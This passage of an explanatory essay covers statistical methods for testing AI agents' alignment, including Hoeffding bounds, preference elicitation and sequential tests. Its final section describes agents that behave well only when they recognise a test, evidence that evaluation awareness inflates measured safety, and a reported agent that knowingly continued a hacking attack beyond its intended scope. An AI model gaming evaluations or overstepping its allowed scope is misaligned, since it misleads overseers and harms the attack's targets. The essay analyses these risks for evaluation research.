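If proof is out of reach, a tester can still bound an agent's average performance by running it. Suppose the reward per step is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so that each run earns between 0 and 10. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the mean of n independent runs is within t of the policy's true average value with probability at least 1 − δ if

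n ≥ 10² × ln(2/δ)/(2t²).

With δ = 0.05, the tester needs 738 runs for an accuracy of 0.5, and about 18,400 for an accuracy of 0.1. These numbers don't depend on how many states the environment has or how large the network is. The tester doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or assume rationality or linear features.

To call the policy near-optimal, the tester also has to know the best possible value, which means solving the environment. For driving, comparing the agent with good human drivers would be more realistic. The tester could then claim that the car is, on average, at most slightly worse than those drivers on the kinds of roads sampled.

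An average over starting situations is weaker than epsilon-alignment, and it is a poor guide to disasters that happen once in a million runs. Sampling also doesn't protect against someone who deliberately uses a secret trigger.

### Few-question tests for language models

No published work appears to test a language model against a target set of values using a few adaptively chosen questions while bounding both false positives and false negatives. Two recent methods provide parts of such a test.

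*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a way to elicit a model's preferences. The researchers describe two possible states of the world and ask the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They ask each question with the options in both orders and combine the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other. The method uses many such answers to map the model's preferences, but it sets no standard that the model could pass or fail.

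*VISTA* (2026) chooses survey questions adaptively to learn human users' values so that a model can adjust to them. After each answer, it updates a probability distribution over the user's values, draws 64 samples from it, and asks the question that should reveal most about the user's answers to a set of target questions. It can stop earlier for some users. To test a model instead, a tester could use the decisive comparisons from an exact preference test as the targets. However, *VISTA* predicts answers with models fitted to earlier human respondents, so if a language model's values were unlike any of theirs, it could skip the questions that would reveal the difference.

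An older statistical method, Wald's sequential test, does limit the chance of error for each agent separately. Suppose a tester has a large pool of questions with known answers and asks randomly drawn questions, each in a new conversation. The tester wants to pass models that would get at most 1% of the pool wrong and fail those that would get at least 5% wrong, with about a 5% chance of error in each case. A fixed-length test needs 181 questions and allows four wrong answers. The sequential test passes a model that gets the first 72 questions right and fails one that gets two of the first eight wrong.

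This guarantee holds regardless of how the model works internally, so it is more useful for general systems than any guarantee based on reward weights. But it covers only answers to questions like those in the pool. A model may answer that it would protect a stranger's data rather than finish a task, but do the opposite when it is given a real task.

### When the agent recognises the test

All these methods, exact or statistical, assume that the agent will later act as it does in tests. An agent could follow the weights (1, 0.5, 0.2) whenever it recognises a test and (1, 0.2, 0.5) otherwise. It would pass every exact test in the five-state environment, but once in use it would go to Y at Fork and lose the tester 2.7.

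If an agent can tell when it is being tested, no list of test questions can show how it behaves otherwise, because every question is part of a test. The problem is similar to that of the car that encountered people and dogs only together. Adding environments helps only if the agent cannot distinguish some of them from real use.

A test becomes considerably weaker even if the agent recognises only some of the questions as tests. Suppose an agent acts wrongly in 5% of cases when it does not recognise a test. If it never recognises one, 59 questions give a 95% chance of catching it. If it recognises 99% of questions and answers those correctly, the tester needs about 5,990 questions for the same chance.

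There is evidence that the concern is realistic. OpenAI's system card of November 2026 reports that its GPT-6.2 Astra model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. Großmann describes an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts about evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that awareness of a test can inflate measured safety. Neither finding shows that a model is hiding a bad goal. A model may be more cautious in a test simply because the prompt resembles examples where caution was right, but the tester's estimate would still be wrong.

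An agent can also know the right answer and not act on it. Großmann quotes from an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Asking this agent what its operators wanted would not have caught it, because it correctly recognised during the attack that it was exceeding the intended scope.

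The tester can reduce the risk by drawing test cases from real use, mixing them with ordinary work and checking a random share of the agent's actions after deployment. The sample then represents how the agent behaves in real use, as long as the agent cannot tell which actions the tester will check. But checking after deployment gives up one of the main advantages of a verification test, which is finding a misaligned agent before it does any harm.
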